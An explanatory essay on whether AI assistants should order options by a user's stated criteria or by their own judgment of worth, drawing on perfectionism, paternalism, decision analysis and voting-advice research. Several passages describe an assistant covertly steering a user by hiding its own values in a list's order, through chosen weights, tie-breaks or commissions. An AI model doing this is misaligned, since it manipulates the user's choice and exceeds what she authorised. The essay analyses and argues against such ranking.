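# Ordering options by the user's own criteria or by the assistant's judgment of their worth

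## What is the difference between ordering by the user's criteria and ordering by worth?

An instrumental ranking orders options by the goals or criteria that the person choosing has given. A perfectionist ranking orders them by how valuable whoever makes the list judges them to be, whether or not the chooser agrees. Librarians and careers advisers have long done both, often without noticing which they were doing. The distinction now matters for AI assistants because people ask them for a hotel, a book or a way to spend Tuesday evenings, and they often answer with a list, which has to put some option first.

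Google DeepMind (2024) expects people to ask assistants to book holidays and manage their social time, and warns that assistants could influence which goals people pursue. Some of that influence may come from the order of options alone, since an option's place in a list can change how likely people are to choose it (the position effect).

### Three evening courses

A user asks an assistant for an evening course, "something cheap and not far away". Three courses still have places.

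| Course | Price | Travel time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: pub-quiz training | £100 | 60 minutes |
| B: pottery | £150 | 15 minutes |
| C: ancient Greek | £120 | 40 minutes |

The order is A, C, B by price and B, C, A by travel time. Both orders are instrumental. Price and travel time are criteria, which are ways of comparing the options, and a criterion's weight is how much it counts relative to the others. This user has given two criteria but no weights, so it is not yet clear that her request determines a single order.

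An assistant with views about how people ought to spend their evenings could order the options by worth. If it judges that reading Homer in the original enlarges the mind, making pots trains the hand and eye, and memorising chart hits for a quiz league does neither, it will list them C, B, A. A different assistant might put the quiz first because it thinks quizzes are sociable and one kind of knowledge is as good as another. What follows does not depend on C, B, A being the right order.

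An assistant that orders options by worth claims to track the value an option has independently of whether the user wants it. Many people doubt that an outsider can judge this. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI agents can have a good of their own, traces the doubt to the liberal claim that agents themselves are the authority on what is good for them. On that reading, someone can accept that some pursuits are better than others and still reject perfectionist ranking, because they object to who does the judging.

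### Perfectionism in philosophy

In philosophy, perfectionism is an ethical theory, not a habit of fussing over details, as Hurka points out in *Perfectionism* (2021). The theory runs from Plato and Aristotle to Marx, Nietzsche and Moore, and it equates the human good with objective goods such as knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals. Ancient Greek ranks high by that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) states the claim precisely: if something is good, it is not good because people desire it, or would desire it under the right conditions. Perfectionism therefore competes with theories that locate the good in satisfied desires. It also competes with hedonism, which locates the good in pleasure.

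Perfectionists disagree about what makes certain goods valuable. Some derive them from human nature. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Dale Dorsey's account of this version, in which a good life for a cat consists in developing whatever makes it a cat, and likewise for humans. Others simply list goods they hold to be objectively valuable. The first group must explain which capacities are central to human nature, and the second must explain why its list contains these items and not others. An assistant that ranked options by worth would have to explain one or the other.

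A perfectionist assistant need not believe in a single correct order, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that perfectionism is compatible with many equally good lives, because people's talents differ and some goods, such as friendship and understanding, may not be comparable. The assistant could decline to rank Greek against pottery and still put both above the quiz.

The term "ranking by worth" is also somewhat broader than the theory. An assistant that put pottery first because it expected pottery to bring the most pleasure would be a hedonist in philosophical terms, but it would still be ranking by worth, because it ordered the list by a value the user hadn't asked about.

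Perfectionism is also a view about what institutions may do. Political perfectionists hold that no general principle forbids the state to promote good ways of living, even when citizens disagree about which ways are good. Their opponents want the state to stay neutral between rival ideas of the good. Joseph Raz is a leading defender of political perfectionism, and Wall's article in *The legacy of Joseph Raz* is about Raz's attempt to combine perfectionism with liberalism.

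An assistant that ranks learning Greek above learning pub trivia doesn't coerce anyone, so its closest political counterpart is a subsidy for the arts, which the encyclopedia gives as an example of promoting the good without coercion. A government can do this in two ways. It may try to help citizens make decisions that are authentically their own, or it may try to draw them towards the more valuable options, and the second can seem insulting in a way that the first does not. An assistant that sets out full prices, dates and journey times is doing something like the first. An assistant that moves Greek to the top because it judges Greek the better use of an evening is doing the second, and only this is perfectionist ranking.

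### A test in two directions

Suppose the assistant answers C, B, A. A reader can't tell from the list alone where the order came from. A user who counts each minute of travel as an extra £1.15 on the price would get the same order from her own criteria, without any opinion about Greek, because the courses would then cost the equivalent of £166, £167.25 and £169.

The two kinds of ranking differ in how they respond to changes in the user's goals and in the assistant's values. Suppose the user now says that money is no object but she must be home early, and nothing else changes. If pottery moves to the top, the order depends on her goals, and if the list stays at C, B, A, it depends on something else. Now suppose she makes her original request, but to an assistant that considers handicraft, rather than Homer, the finest use of free time. An instrumental order stays the same because the prices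 and distances haven't changed, while a perfectionist order now starts with pottery.

| | Order moves with the assistant's values | Order does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Order moves with the user's goals** | A blend of the two | Instrumental |
| **Order does not** | Perfectionist | Neither: alphabetical, random, or set by someone else's interest |

In this test, "the assistant's values" has to mean its views about which pursuits are worth choosing. If the change also removed its honesty or its willingness to help, an instrumental order would change too, and we would learn nothing from the result. The change on the user's side has to be to what she wants, not to her abilities. Many perfectionists think the best pursuit for a person depends on her talents, so if a user mentions that she failed French three times, a perfectionist has a reason to rank Greek lower even though her wishes haven't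 changed.

Some philosophers hold that an activity adds value to a person's life only if the person endorses it, which makes the distinction harder to draw. An assistant that built this condition into its idea of worth would change its ordering if the user's concerns changed or if its own values changed. It therefore belongs in the "blend" cell, which seems right.

The same cell also covers a more ordinary case. A user who asks for "cheap and not far away" leaves the assistant to decide how many pounds a shorter journey is worth. If the assistant picks whichever figure puts Greek first, the order will still shift when she changes her request, so the assistant will seem to be following her criteria. The bias shows up only when the assistant's values are changed.

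### Requests that call for judgment

Sometimes the user invites the assistant's opinion. She asks of the three courses, "Which is best?" She may mean best for someone short of money and time, in which case her earlier criteria still apply. Or she may want to know what the assistant thinks. If so, a list headed by Greek is perfectionist but also does what she asked, because she wanted a judgment of worth. If she withdraws the question, the assistant should stop ranking by worth. Her wording often won't show which she meant, but the assistant can cover both in two sentences, naming the course that fits her budget and then the one it would rate highest.

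In other requests the criterion is itself evaluative. Someone who wants "a good novel for the train" has supplied a criterion, but nobody can apply it without judging novels. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that such cases are typical. On their account, people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, using what philosophers call thick evaluative concepts (words such as "gripping" or "cruel", which describe and appraise at once). A record of which novels a user picked over others leaves out those reasons and values. So the assistant has to work with the concept, and the difficulty is deciding whose version of it to use.

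Writing about medical ethics in *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes two standards by which someone's value judgment could be mistaken. One consists of the person's own judgments under suitable conditions, such as when she has thought them through or fully imagined the alternatives. The other lies wholly outside her point of view. A reader who loves tight plots and skips descriptions of weather has her own standard for good novels, and an assistant can rank by it without agreeing with it. The two-way test then applies within the criterion, so the list should change if her taste changes but not if the assistant's does. But by "good" she may mean good in the judgment of people who know about novels, and then neither her present taste nor the assistant's should decide the order.

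In the third mixed case, the user asks "What evening courses are there?" and gives no criterion, but some course must still come first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has met the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people while leaving every option open. He and the economist Richard Thaler want nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, admits that this standard gives no unique answer when people have no prior preference. In his example, Mary's employer or government might enrol her by default in a cheap health plan with thin coverage or an expensive one with broad coverage. She prefers whichever plan she is given and doesn't want to switch. Similarly, a user who sees pottery first may take it up and be glad, but she would have been just as glad of Greek if it had come first,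 so her later satisfaction can't justify either order.

Sunstein thinks such cases require some direct inquiry into people's welfare, or into what informed people select when they choose actively. The standard still rules out steering someone into an outcome that she dislikes. An inquiry into welfare could measure how satisfied former students of each course are, so it doesn't have to be perfectionist, but it introduces a judgment that the user never made.

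The assistant can also ask the user what her criteria are. In *Synergizing Human-AI Agency* (2023), a study of AI agents for services such as libraries, one participant admired how a human librarian ends an answer by asking whether it met the need, and another wanted the AI to ask which aspects of a record player the person wanted to compare. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists helping users to articulate and clarify their goals among the technology's main opportunities, and *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) favors an AI that asks open questions over one that nudges people into predetermined pathways. Once the user answers, the assistant can order the options by her criteria. But the question itself can influence those criteria. "Do you care more about price or distance?" leaves out difficulty, company and the chance of reading Homer, and a user with no settled criteria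 may well adopt the ones on offer.

### Means, ends and commissions

Ordering by worth partly overlaps with paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for acting paternalistically towards someone: the act interferes with her liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the actor does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. Weak paternalists accept interference with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends, such as making someone who prefers safety to convenience wear a seat belt. Strong paternalists would also override people's ends, such as by making a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he truly prefers the wind in his hair.

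Sunstein compares paternalism about means to a satellite navigator, which is meant to find a better route than the driver would but lets her choose the destination. Suppose the user asks for the evening courses in order of price, and the assistant knows that fares over the term would add £60 for the quiz, £20 for Greek and nothing for pottery, which is within walking distance. The full costs are then £140 for Greek (C), £150 for pottery (B) and £160 for the quiz (A). An assistant that ranks by full cost therefore lists C, B, A, the same order as ranking by worth, though it hasn't considered what the courses are worth. It has overridden the user's method of saving money in order to save her money. If it tells her about the fares and she agrees to rank by full cost, its ranking is no longer even weakly paternalistic.

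Economists call costs of this kind "shrouded attributes", which buyers overlook because they stand out less than the purchase price. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013) uses them to defend fuel-economy standards for cars. On this defence, the standards are compulsory but serve drivers' own ends, since drivers want to keep their total costs down and merely fail to notice the fuel. A list with Greek at the top compels nobody but may ignore people's goals entirely, so whether a measure compels people is a separate question from whether it respects their ends. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, proposes AI "choice engines" that would preserve freedom of choice and help people overcome missing information and behavioural biases. Insofar as they do only that, they help people with the means to their own ends.

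People can disagree about whether the order of a list interferes with anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism, it is doubtful that a warning on a cigarette packet interferes with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, and a strict reader could say the same of a list. Ben-Moshe's broader definition covers interference with a person's decision-making, including manipulation, that is contrary or indifferent to her values. If someone asks for cheap, nearby restaurants, a list that puts Greek ones first is at least indifferent to her values. Whether it also interferes with her decision depends on how strongly position affects choice, which experiments can test.

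According to the abstract of *Perfectionism and Paternalism*, perfectionism in politics does not entail paternalism, and not all paternalism is perfectionist. The same is true of ordering lists. The assistant that corrects for fares may be mildly paternalistic, but it takes no view about worth. An assistant that promotes Greek so that classical learning survives is perfectionist but not paternalistic, because it is not acting for the user's sake. Ranking by worth for a user who asked for it is not paternalistic either, because she has consented. An assistant is both perfectionist and paternalistic when it puts Greek first, unasked, because it judges that this user's life would go better with Greek than with quizzes.

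Means and ends can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that in January the user told the assistant she was tired of wasting her evenings on quizzes and wanted to learn a language, and in September she asks for quiz training. Putting Greek first would override what she wants now for what she has said she cares about more. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism and thinks it easier to justify than imposing an outside standard, though he concedes that nobody can know for certain that a person's earlier judgments reveal her true self. By the two-way test this order is still instrumental, because it serves goals she has given and not the assistant's. But if the assistant stops relying on what she said in January and starts guessing what a wiser version of her would say, its own opinions could easily shape the guess.

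Ordering options for a seller's profit fails the third condition of paternalism, since the aim is not the user's good. It is not perfectionist either, because a commission is not a judgment of worth. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* includes bankers and rental-car companies among those who can act paternalistically, so the motive matters here, not who is acting. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues for a presumption in favour of people's informed and unbiased judgments. It notes that the self-interest of those who interfere could strengthen this presumption, but then sets the point aside.

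If the Greek school pays the highest commission, the commission can produce the order C, B, A, just as fares or a love of Homer can. That order changes when the payments change, but not when the user's goals or the assistant's values do. A company may also sincerely believe in Greek while profiting from it. The way to find out which motive determines the order is to remove the commission and see whether Greek stays first.

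## Do the user's stated criteria settle the order?

The user who asked for "something cheap and not far away" gave two criteria but didn't say how to turn them into a ranking. To do that, the assistant has to measure each course on each criterion, put pounds and minutes on a common scale, weight the criteria, combine the weighted scores and break any ties. There are several reasonable methods for each step, and they often produce different lists.

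### From two criteria to one list

Measuring the options involves choices, because the price could be the fee alone or the fee plus fares, and the journey could start from her home or her office. Some quantities are also uncertain. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) sets out the standard procedure, which is to list an option's possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability, and add up the products. If the bus to the Greek class takes 35 minutes on three evenings out of four and 55 on the fourth, the expected journey is 40 minutes. But a user with a babysitter to relieve may care much more about the 55-minute evenings than about the average.

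Suppose she accepts the advertised fees and average times, and price matters somewhat more to her, so the assistant gives price a weight of 0.6 and travel time a weight of 0.4. It can't add £120 to 40 minutes, so it has to convert both into scores. One common method gives the worst course on each criterion 0, the best 1, and the others proportional scores in between. Greek is £30 cheaper than the most expensive course, and the prices span £50, so its price score is 30/50, or 0.60. Another common method divides the best value by each course's value, which gives Greek a price score of 100/120, or 0.83.

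| Course | Price (worst to best) | Travel (worst to best) | Total | Price (division) | Travel (division) | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: quiz, £100, 60 min | 1.00 | 0.00 | **0.60** | 1.00 | 0.25 | **0.70** |
| B: pottery, £150, 15 min | 0.00 | 1.00 | **0.40** | 0.67 | 1.00 | **0.80** |
| C: Greek, £120, 40 min | 0.60 | 0.44 | **0.54** | 0.83 | 0.38 | **0.65** |

Scaling from worst to best gives the order A, C, B, while division gives B, A, C. Pottery (B) moves from last to first even though the prices, times and weights are the same.

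This happens because each weight multiplies a score, and the two methods spread the scores differently. On the worst-to-best scale, the £50 range in price and the 45-minute range in travel each cover one full point, so price counts for more, as the user wanted. Under division, the price range covers a third of a point, because £150 is one and a half times £100. The travel range covers three-quarters of a point, because 60 minutes is four times 15. After weighting, the largest possible difference is worth 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 for price and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for travel, so travel counts for more, even though the user said price mattered more.

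Division also makes a minute saved on a short journey count for more than a minute saved on a long one. Cutting the journey from 60 minutes to 40 adds 0.125 to the travel score, while cutting it from 40 to 15 adds 0.625. Greek (C) therefore gets little credit for being nearer than the quiz, and it drops to last place. No fixed value per minute could put it there. If the user would pay less than £1 to save a minute, the order is A, C, B. Between £1 and £1.20 Greek comes first, and above £1.20 the order is B, C, A. Someone who can cycle for 15 minutes but needs a bus for anything longer might value travel time in the way that division implies, but this user hasn't said so.

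The assistant could also multiply the criteria instead of adding them. It would raise each price to the power 0.6 and each travel time to the power 0.4, multiply the two, and put the lowest product first. Pottery then gets 60, Greek 77 and the quiz 82, which is a third order from the same two weights.

An assistant that has no weights might treat the criteria equally and think this neutral. On the worst-to-best scale, equal weights make saving £50 worth the same as saving 45 minutes, or about £1.11 a minute. That falls inside the narrow band in which Greek wins. Greek scores 0.52 and the other two score 0.50, so all three tie if the assistant rounds to one decimal place. If it then breaks the tie alphabetically (ancient Greek, pottery, pub quiz), it gets C, B, A, the order that the admirer of Homer wanted.

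Decision analysts deal with the problem of scales through swing weighting. The assistant asks the user to imagine a course that costs £150 and takes an hour to reach, then asks whether she would rather cut the price to £100 or the journey to 15 minutes. Suppose she picks the price cut and says the shorter journey would matter two-thirds as much. Her weights are then 0.6 for price and 0.4 for travel time, and they apply to these worst-to-best ranges. Asking "How important is price to you?" wouldn't tell her which difference in price to consider.

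If the ranges change, the weights must change too. Suppose a wine-tasting course is added at £250. It is an hour away, like the quiz, but costs more, so nobody with these two criteria would choose it. If the assistant rescales price to run from £250 to £100 and keeps the old weights, pottery gets 0.80, Greek 0.70 and the quiz 0.60, which reverses the original order. The price range is now three times as wide, so under swing weighting price should count three times as much relative to travel time, assuming each pound matters equally to her. The weights become 0.82 for price and 0.18 for travel time, which restores the original order of quiz, Greek, pottery, with the wine last.

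### Doing without weights

Strict priority is the simplest way to avoid weights. The assistant ranks by price and looks at travel time only when two prices are equal. This gives A, C, B and needs no common scale, but a course that cost a penny less would come first even if it were four hours away. Few people who say "cheap and not far away" mean that. A softer version sets a cut-off, such as £130, and orders everything under it by distance. Greek then comes first and the quiz second, while pottery misses the cut-off. But someone has to choose the cut-off, and at £110 the quiz would come first.

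A more cautious approach uses dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The quiz dominates the wine tasting, so the assistant can drop the wine tasting without knowing how the user weights the criteria. It can't drop anything else, because each of the three original courses is either cheaper or nearer than each of the others.

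Dominance is more useful when there are many options. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) describes a project in which researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers. One ranked patients by medical urgency minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. The researchers compared total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distances and the spread of transplants across levels of severity. They identified the dominated policies and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. A user may be glad for an assistant to do the same, but the assistant still has to show her the remaining options in some order.

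### Arrow's theorem with criteria in place of voters

The assistant could also ignore how much the courses differ and use only their order on each criterion. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this approach runs into trouble. His theorem is about combining voters' rankings into a collective ranking, but the proof works equally well for criteria. It assumes at least three options and a finite number of criteria, two or more, each of which supplies only an order. It then sets four conditions on the rule that combines them:

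- The rule produces a complete and consistent overall order, whatever the orders on the separate criteria happen to be.
- If one option is better than another on every criterion, it comes higher overall.
- The overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each criterion, and not on what else is available.
- No single criterion settles every comparison regardless of the others.

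Arrow concluded that no rule meets all four. Strict priority meets the first three but fails the last, since price alone determines the order whenever prices differ. A points system fails the third, because adding a course that isn't worth choosing can change the winner. If each course gets two points for coming first on a criterion, one for second and none for last, all three courses tie on two points. If we add a chess course at £110 and 65 minutes, which the quiz beats on both criteria, and award points from three down to zero, the quiz wins with four points. If the extra course is instead life drawing at £160 and 20 minutes, which pottery beats on both criteria, pottery wins.

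The first condition requires a rule for every possible combination of orders. That is arguably too strict for a single decision, since this user needs only one list. But a general-purpose assistant gets requests of every kind, and without such a rule it has to improvise each time, which leaves room for its own preferences.

Comparable scales avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem assumes that each criterion only ranks the options. With the swing weights, a minute of travel is worth about 74p to this user, so the quiz has an effective cost of £144, Greek £150 and pottery £161. These figures stay the same when a chess course opens, and neither price nor travel time settles every comparison. Besides the prices and times, the assistant needs to know how a pound compares with a minute, which it can get from the user or make up.

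### Options that have no order

Most people can imagine putting a price on a minute, but other comparisons are harder. Suppose the user also cares about what she would be doing each week, and finds neither reading Homer nor making pots better than the other. They might be equally good for her. To test this, suppose the Greek school takes £5 off its fee. If the two courses had been exactly equal, she would now prefer Greek, because she prefers the cheaper Greek course to the same course at full price. So if she still has no preference, they weren't equal.

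This is the small-improvement argument. Options are incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal, and some philosophers call some of these pairs "on a par". Wang's example is Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. A slightly larger contribution to the war wouldn't have settled the matter for him. Such choices can also be minor, as in Wang's other example, a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona.

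A minority of philosophers think that in such a pair, either one option is better or the two are equal, and the chooser doesn't know which. Wang disagrees, because the student could have known exactly what each choice would bring about and still have found the decision hard. Even if the minority is right and a correct order exists, the assistant can hardly claim to have derived it from the user's criteria if she can't find it by reflecting on her own values.

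A single ranked list can't represent incommensurable options accurately. Suppose the options are pottery at £150, pottery at £145, and Greek. The user prefers the cheaper pottery to the more expensive one, and Greek is incommensurable with both. Putting Greek first implies that it is better than both pottery options, putting it last implies that it is worse than both, and putting it between them implies that it is better than one and worse than the other. A tie doesn't help, because if Greek ties with the £150 pottery, it must rank below the £145 pottery. Grouping options in tiers avoids some of these false comparisons.

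A weighted sum hides incommensurability because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Wang concludes that an agent built to maximise such a sum can't detect incommensurability. Showing only the undominated options doesn't reveal it either. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be undominated if each does better on some objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard.

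Incommensurability makes it hard to order a list whether or not one accepts the uses perfectionists make of it. Villiger thinks AI can still help when options are on a par, by helping people commit to one and thereby create new reasons for it. He also argues that if the values of the options don't determine a rational choice without AI, AI assistance doesn't change that. So if the user ends up preferring Greek, her preference may be rational, but it comes from her commitment and not from the criteria she started with.

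### Goals that are too vague to rank by

If she had asked for "a fulfilling hobby", the assistant would have had to specify the goal before measuring anything, which means replacing it with a more definite goal that would be a way of achieving the original. The table has no column for fulfilment. The assistant also couldn't treat fulfilment as a distant effect and look up which course causes the most of it, because it wouldn't yet know what counts as fulfilment.

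"Fulfilling" could mean several things. If a fulfilling hobby is one she keeps getting better at for years, Greek probably comes first and the quiz last. If it is one that gives her something to show for each evening, pottery comes first. If it is one that gives her a regular group of friends, the quiz does. The assistant could measure the hobbies against any of these definitions, but each leads to a different order. It could also combine them, but then it would have to choose scales and weights again, this time for criteria the user never mentioned.

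A vague goal still rules some things out. If the assistant decided that fulfilment meant the most teaching hours per pound, the user could rightly say that she didn't mean that. So some specifications of her goal can be better than others by her own standards, even though her words don't pick out a single one. An assistant that proposes a specification and lets her correct it is still working out her goal. If it chooses "getting better for years" without telling her, because it admires scholarship, it is ranking by its own judgment of worth, even if it then does the arithmetic correctly.

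### Voting advice applications

Voting advice applications raise all of these issues, and researchers have measured how much they matter. These online tools ask voters whether they agree with a set of policy statements, then rank parties or candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. The tools take no position on which policies are right, so their ranking is meant to be instrumental. *Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of eligible Danes used one before the 2022 general election, and that 45% of users said they followed its advice.

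*A normative set of criteria to increase political competence* lists four decisions that developers can't avoid: which issues to include, where each party stands on them, how to score the distance between two answers, and how much weight to give each issue. It argues that existing tools don't sufficiently respect how users themselves compare and combine issues.

The user's goal, "a party that agrees with me", is vague, and choosing the issues makes it specific. Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, tested how much that choice could matter in Smartvote, the main Swiss voting advice tool, using real answers from voters and candidates. By picking questions from the existing questionnaire to suit one party, they could increase how often it was recommended by more than 261%. This is the best case for someone trying to cheat, and an honest editor would have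 a much smaller effect.

The formula for distance matters even when the questions stay the same. For example, a voter might agree with three statements. Party X strongly agrees with all three, while Party Y agrees with two and disagrees with the third. The answers range from −2 for "strongly disagree" to 2 for "strongly agree", with 0 as neutral.

| Formula | Party X | Party Y | Better match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
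| Number of identical answers | 0 | 2 | Y |
| Sum of the differences (Manhattan distance) | 3 | 2 | Y |
| Square root of the summed squared differences (Euclidean distance) | 1.73 | 2 | X |
| Sum of the products of the answers (directional score) | 6 | 1 | X |

Euclidean distance penalises one large disagreement more than several small ones, while the directional score gives a higher score to a party that is firmly on the voter's side. Each formula reflects a defensible idea of agreement, and developers use different ones. The Dutch tool StemWijzer counts identical answers, Smartvote uses Euclidean distance, and the Danish tool that Knudsen and colleagues examined uses Manhattan distance.

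Some tools also reduce the answers to positions on a few dimensions, such as left to right, before measuring distance. Louwerse and Rosema (2014), in *The design effects of voting advice applications*, recomputed the advice for actual StemWijzer users under alternative spatial models and distance measures. A majority would have received different advice under another spatial model, and how often a party came first depended strongly on the method. In the Swiss data, Berdoz and colleagues found that the number of times a party was recommended could shift by up to 105% when the matching method changed.

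Weights cause trouble even when users set them, because developers choose the numbers behind the words or buttons that users select. Smartvote lets voters raise or lower the weight of a question, but doesn't show next to the question that this multiplies it by 2 or by ½. Since the formula applies the weight before squaring, a question with double weight adds four times as much to the sum of squares. In the tool that Knudsen and colleagues studied, marking a question as important makes it count twice, or three times if the candidate has marked it too.

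Astante, Sinatra and Sekara (2026), in *It Takes So Little to Change So Much*, used a freedom of information request to obtain the code of another Danish tool, run by the newspaper *Politiken*. The tool uses a table of penalty points. When a user and a candidate give the same answer, it adds no penalty if she has marked the question important, but 12 points if she has marked it unimportant. A user who marks all 20 questions unimportant and agrees with a candidate on every one therefore sees a match of 66%. When the researchers added one point to one of the penalties for identical answers, the top candidate or set of tied top candidates changed for 23 to 27% of simulated users, and the top party changed for about 8 to 10%. However, the simulated users answered at random, while real voters' opinions tend to be correlated, so the figures for an actual electorate may well differ.

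Knudsen and colleagues simulated voters more realistically by altering some of the answers that real candidates gave in the 2026 Danish election. They asked how far "strongly agree" should be from "agree", compared with the distance from "agree" to neutral. The tool treats the two distances as equal, as in the scores for parties X and Y. If the first distance were half the second, X would be 1.5 units from the voter and Y still 2, making X the better match even by Manhattan distance.

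In the simulation, voters' answers stayed the same, but doubling the distance changed the top candidates for 37.7% of voters and the top parties for 21.9%. Halving it changed them for 28.2% and 16.6%. A shorter distance favoured candidates with strong views and a longer one favoured moderates, and nobody knows which distance is correct. Knudsen and colleagues estimate that such changes could move between 4 and 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark, but they call these figures loose upper bounds, and the calculation assumes that everyone who reports following the advice votes for whichever party comes top. The result about individual lists is much more secure.

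The voters' answers still matter a good deal. Rosema and Louwerse (2016), in *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications*, converted the answers that 7,318 Dutch users had given on a 101-point slider to shorter scales. The best match stayed the same for 89% of users with 11 points, 73% with five and 49% with two. Yet the five-point scores for all the parties correlated at 0.95 with the original ones. A user's answers therefore determined most of the result, including roughly which parties were close to her and which were far away, but the order of the few near the top depended on the details of the method.

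Rosema and Louwerse recommend that tools present a list of preferences instead of focusing on a single best match. Both Danish tools focus on the top match. *Politiken*'s gives almost half the page to the top candidate's picture and percentage. The one that Knudsen and colleagues studied shows the next two candidates in much smaller pictures, and users must click a button to see the others.

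## What is the case for ordering by the user's own criteria?

A user's criteria may allow several orders, but they rule out many others. Two main arguments support keeping to the orders they allow, one based on what the user knows and the other on what she has asked the assistant to do. The arguments usually support the same lists, but they have different weaknesses.

### The argument from knowledge

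1. Which option is best for someone depends on her aims and circumstances.
2. She knows her aims and circumstances better than an outside adviser does.
3. So an order based on what she says about them will tend to serve her better than one based on the adviser's general views.

The best-known version of this case comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on AI and freedom of choice, quotes his claim that outsiders who intervene in someone's life rely on "general presumptions", which may be wrong or may not fit the case. For example, the presumption that Greek enlarges the mind could be true of most people but false of a user who spent six years dreading Latin lessons, or irrelevant to someone whose widowed brother goes to the quiz.

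The economist Friedrich Hayek added that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner can collect it. Our user knows that the bus stop by the pottery studio is unlit and that she is exhausted after a Tuesday shift, but she may not think to mention either. Hayek's point is therefore a reason to prefer her criteria to the assistant's general views. But the criteria in her request are only part of what she knows, so she has to be able to correct the list.

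The second premise is a claim about who knows more, and better technology could make it false. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, accepts part of the premise. In their basic form, his choice engines do instrumental ranking. They take information about a person and her preferences and recommend one or more options. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on its battery. A choice engine for cars might label three models Good, Better and Best.

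But Sunstein also wants them to correct people's mistakes, such as those caused by present bias, which is giving too little weight to the future. He cites research by Gillingham and colleagues, who found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4%, as only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. He also cites studies in which buyers responded sensibly to fuel prices, and he says that regulators must demonstrate present bias and not just assert it.

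On this view, people know their own tastes but may be wrong about facts or lack self-control. That is a reason to add fuel costs to the price of a car, or bus fares to the price of a course, but not to rank options by worth, because having better information about fuel doesn't make an assistant a better judge of which goals are worth having. Perfectionists can reply that nobody has a reason to serve a bad goal, however well the user knows what they want, but that argument doesn't depend on who knows more.

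Sunstein's engines could also depart from the user's goals if they included the cost of carbon emissions by default, rather than only when the buyer asks. Some cars would then move up the list for the sake of other people, whether or not the buyer cared about emissions. Sunstein, who sets this cost at $100 a ton for simplicity, suggests that an engine could show buyers the ranking both with and without it.

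Sunstein also gives evidence that help designed for everyone can fail to reach the people who need it. Calorie labels seem to affect people without self-control problems more than people with them. In a large sample, the average person said they would pay about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. He concludes that help should fit the individual. A single ranking of worth for all users would fit individuals badly, although a perfectionist who took account of each user's talents could do better.

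### Choosing as practice

Mill also had a reason for leaving choices to people that doesn't depend on what they know. He thought that people develop perception and judgment only by making choices, just as they strengthen muscles by using them. Sunstein says the words of *On Liberty* are epistemic "but the music is romantic", and Cosmos Institute accuses him of then addressing only the epistemic argument. In its view, a person who always accepts the engine's recommendation may get better cars but lose the ability to judge them, so that she could still opt out but couldn't tell when she should.

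The essay cites an experiment in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments and 17% lower on exams taken without it. Choosing an evening course is not much like doing schoolwork, so this is weak evidence about lists of options. The argument also counts somewhat against instrumental ranking, because a user can take the first course on a list without weighing anything, whoever supplied the criteria. It favours an assistant that makes her decide how much she would pay for a shorter journey over one that guesses.

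Cosmos Institute also objects to the engine deciding what counts as a bias. A user who likes quizzes because they are fun tonight may be short-sighted, or she may simply value fun tonight. If the engine decides which is true, it has started to choose her goals, while she may believe it is only helping her pursue them. This danger is greatest when the engine corrects her without telling her. If it tells her "this order includes fares, which add £60 to the quiz", she can disagree.

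### The argument from authorisation

The other main argument would apply even to an assistant that knew everything about the user.

1. An assistant that orders options at a user's request is acting for her.
2. Someone who acts for another person has discretion only over what that person has handed over.
3. A user who asks for courses that are cheap and nearby hasn't handed over the question of which courses are worth taking.
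4. So the assistant shouldn't use the order of the list to answer that question.

If you give a friend £5 to buy a loaf of bread and he brings back brown because the shop has run out of white, he has used his discretion well. If he brings back a book of poems, he has exceeded it, even if he is right that you need the book more. Similarly, a user who asks for a cheap, nearby course without saying how to weigh price against distance leaves the assistant some discretion, but only for finding a cheap, nearby course. If she asks which course the assistant thinks is most worthwhile, it can tell her, because she has asked for its judgment of worth.

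A list that answers a request for cheap, nearby courses appears to be ordered by price and distance, so the assistant shouldn't hide its opinion about Greek in the order. One might object that a list is only advice, and that people don't need permission to base advice on their own judgment. A friend who recommends a film doesn't first ask for your criteria. But he presents it as his own recommendation, and the assistant can likewise add its opinion about Greek, labeled as such.

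A stronger objection is that the assistant doesn't act only for the user. It also has instructions from the company that built it and from any other company that deployed it. A college could reasonably tell its assistant to list only the college's own courses, just as a librarian can recommend only books that the library holds. Such instructions limit what the user can delegate to the assistant, but they don't authorize it to judge how she should live. If the college wanted its assistant to promote the classics, it could say so, and users could decide whether they wanted that kind of help.

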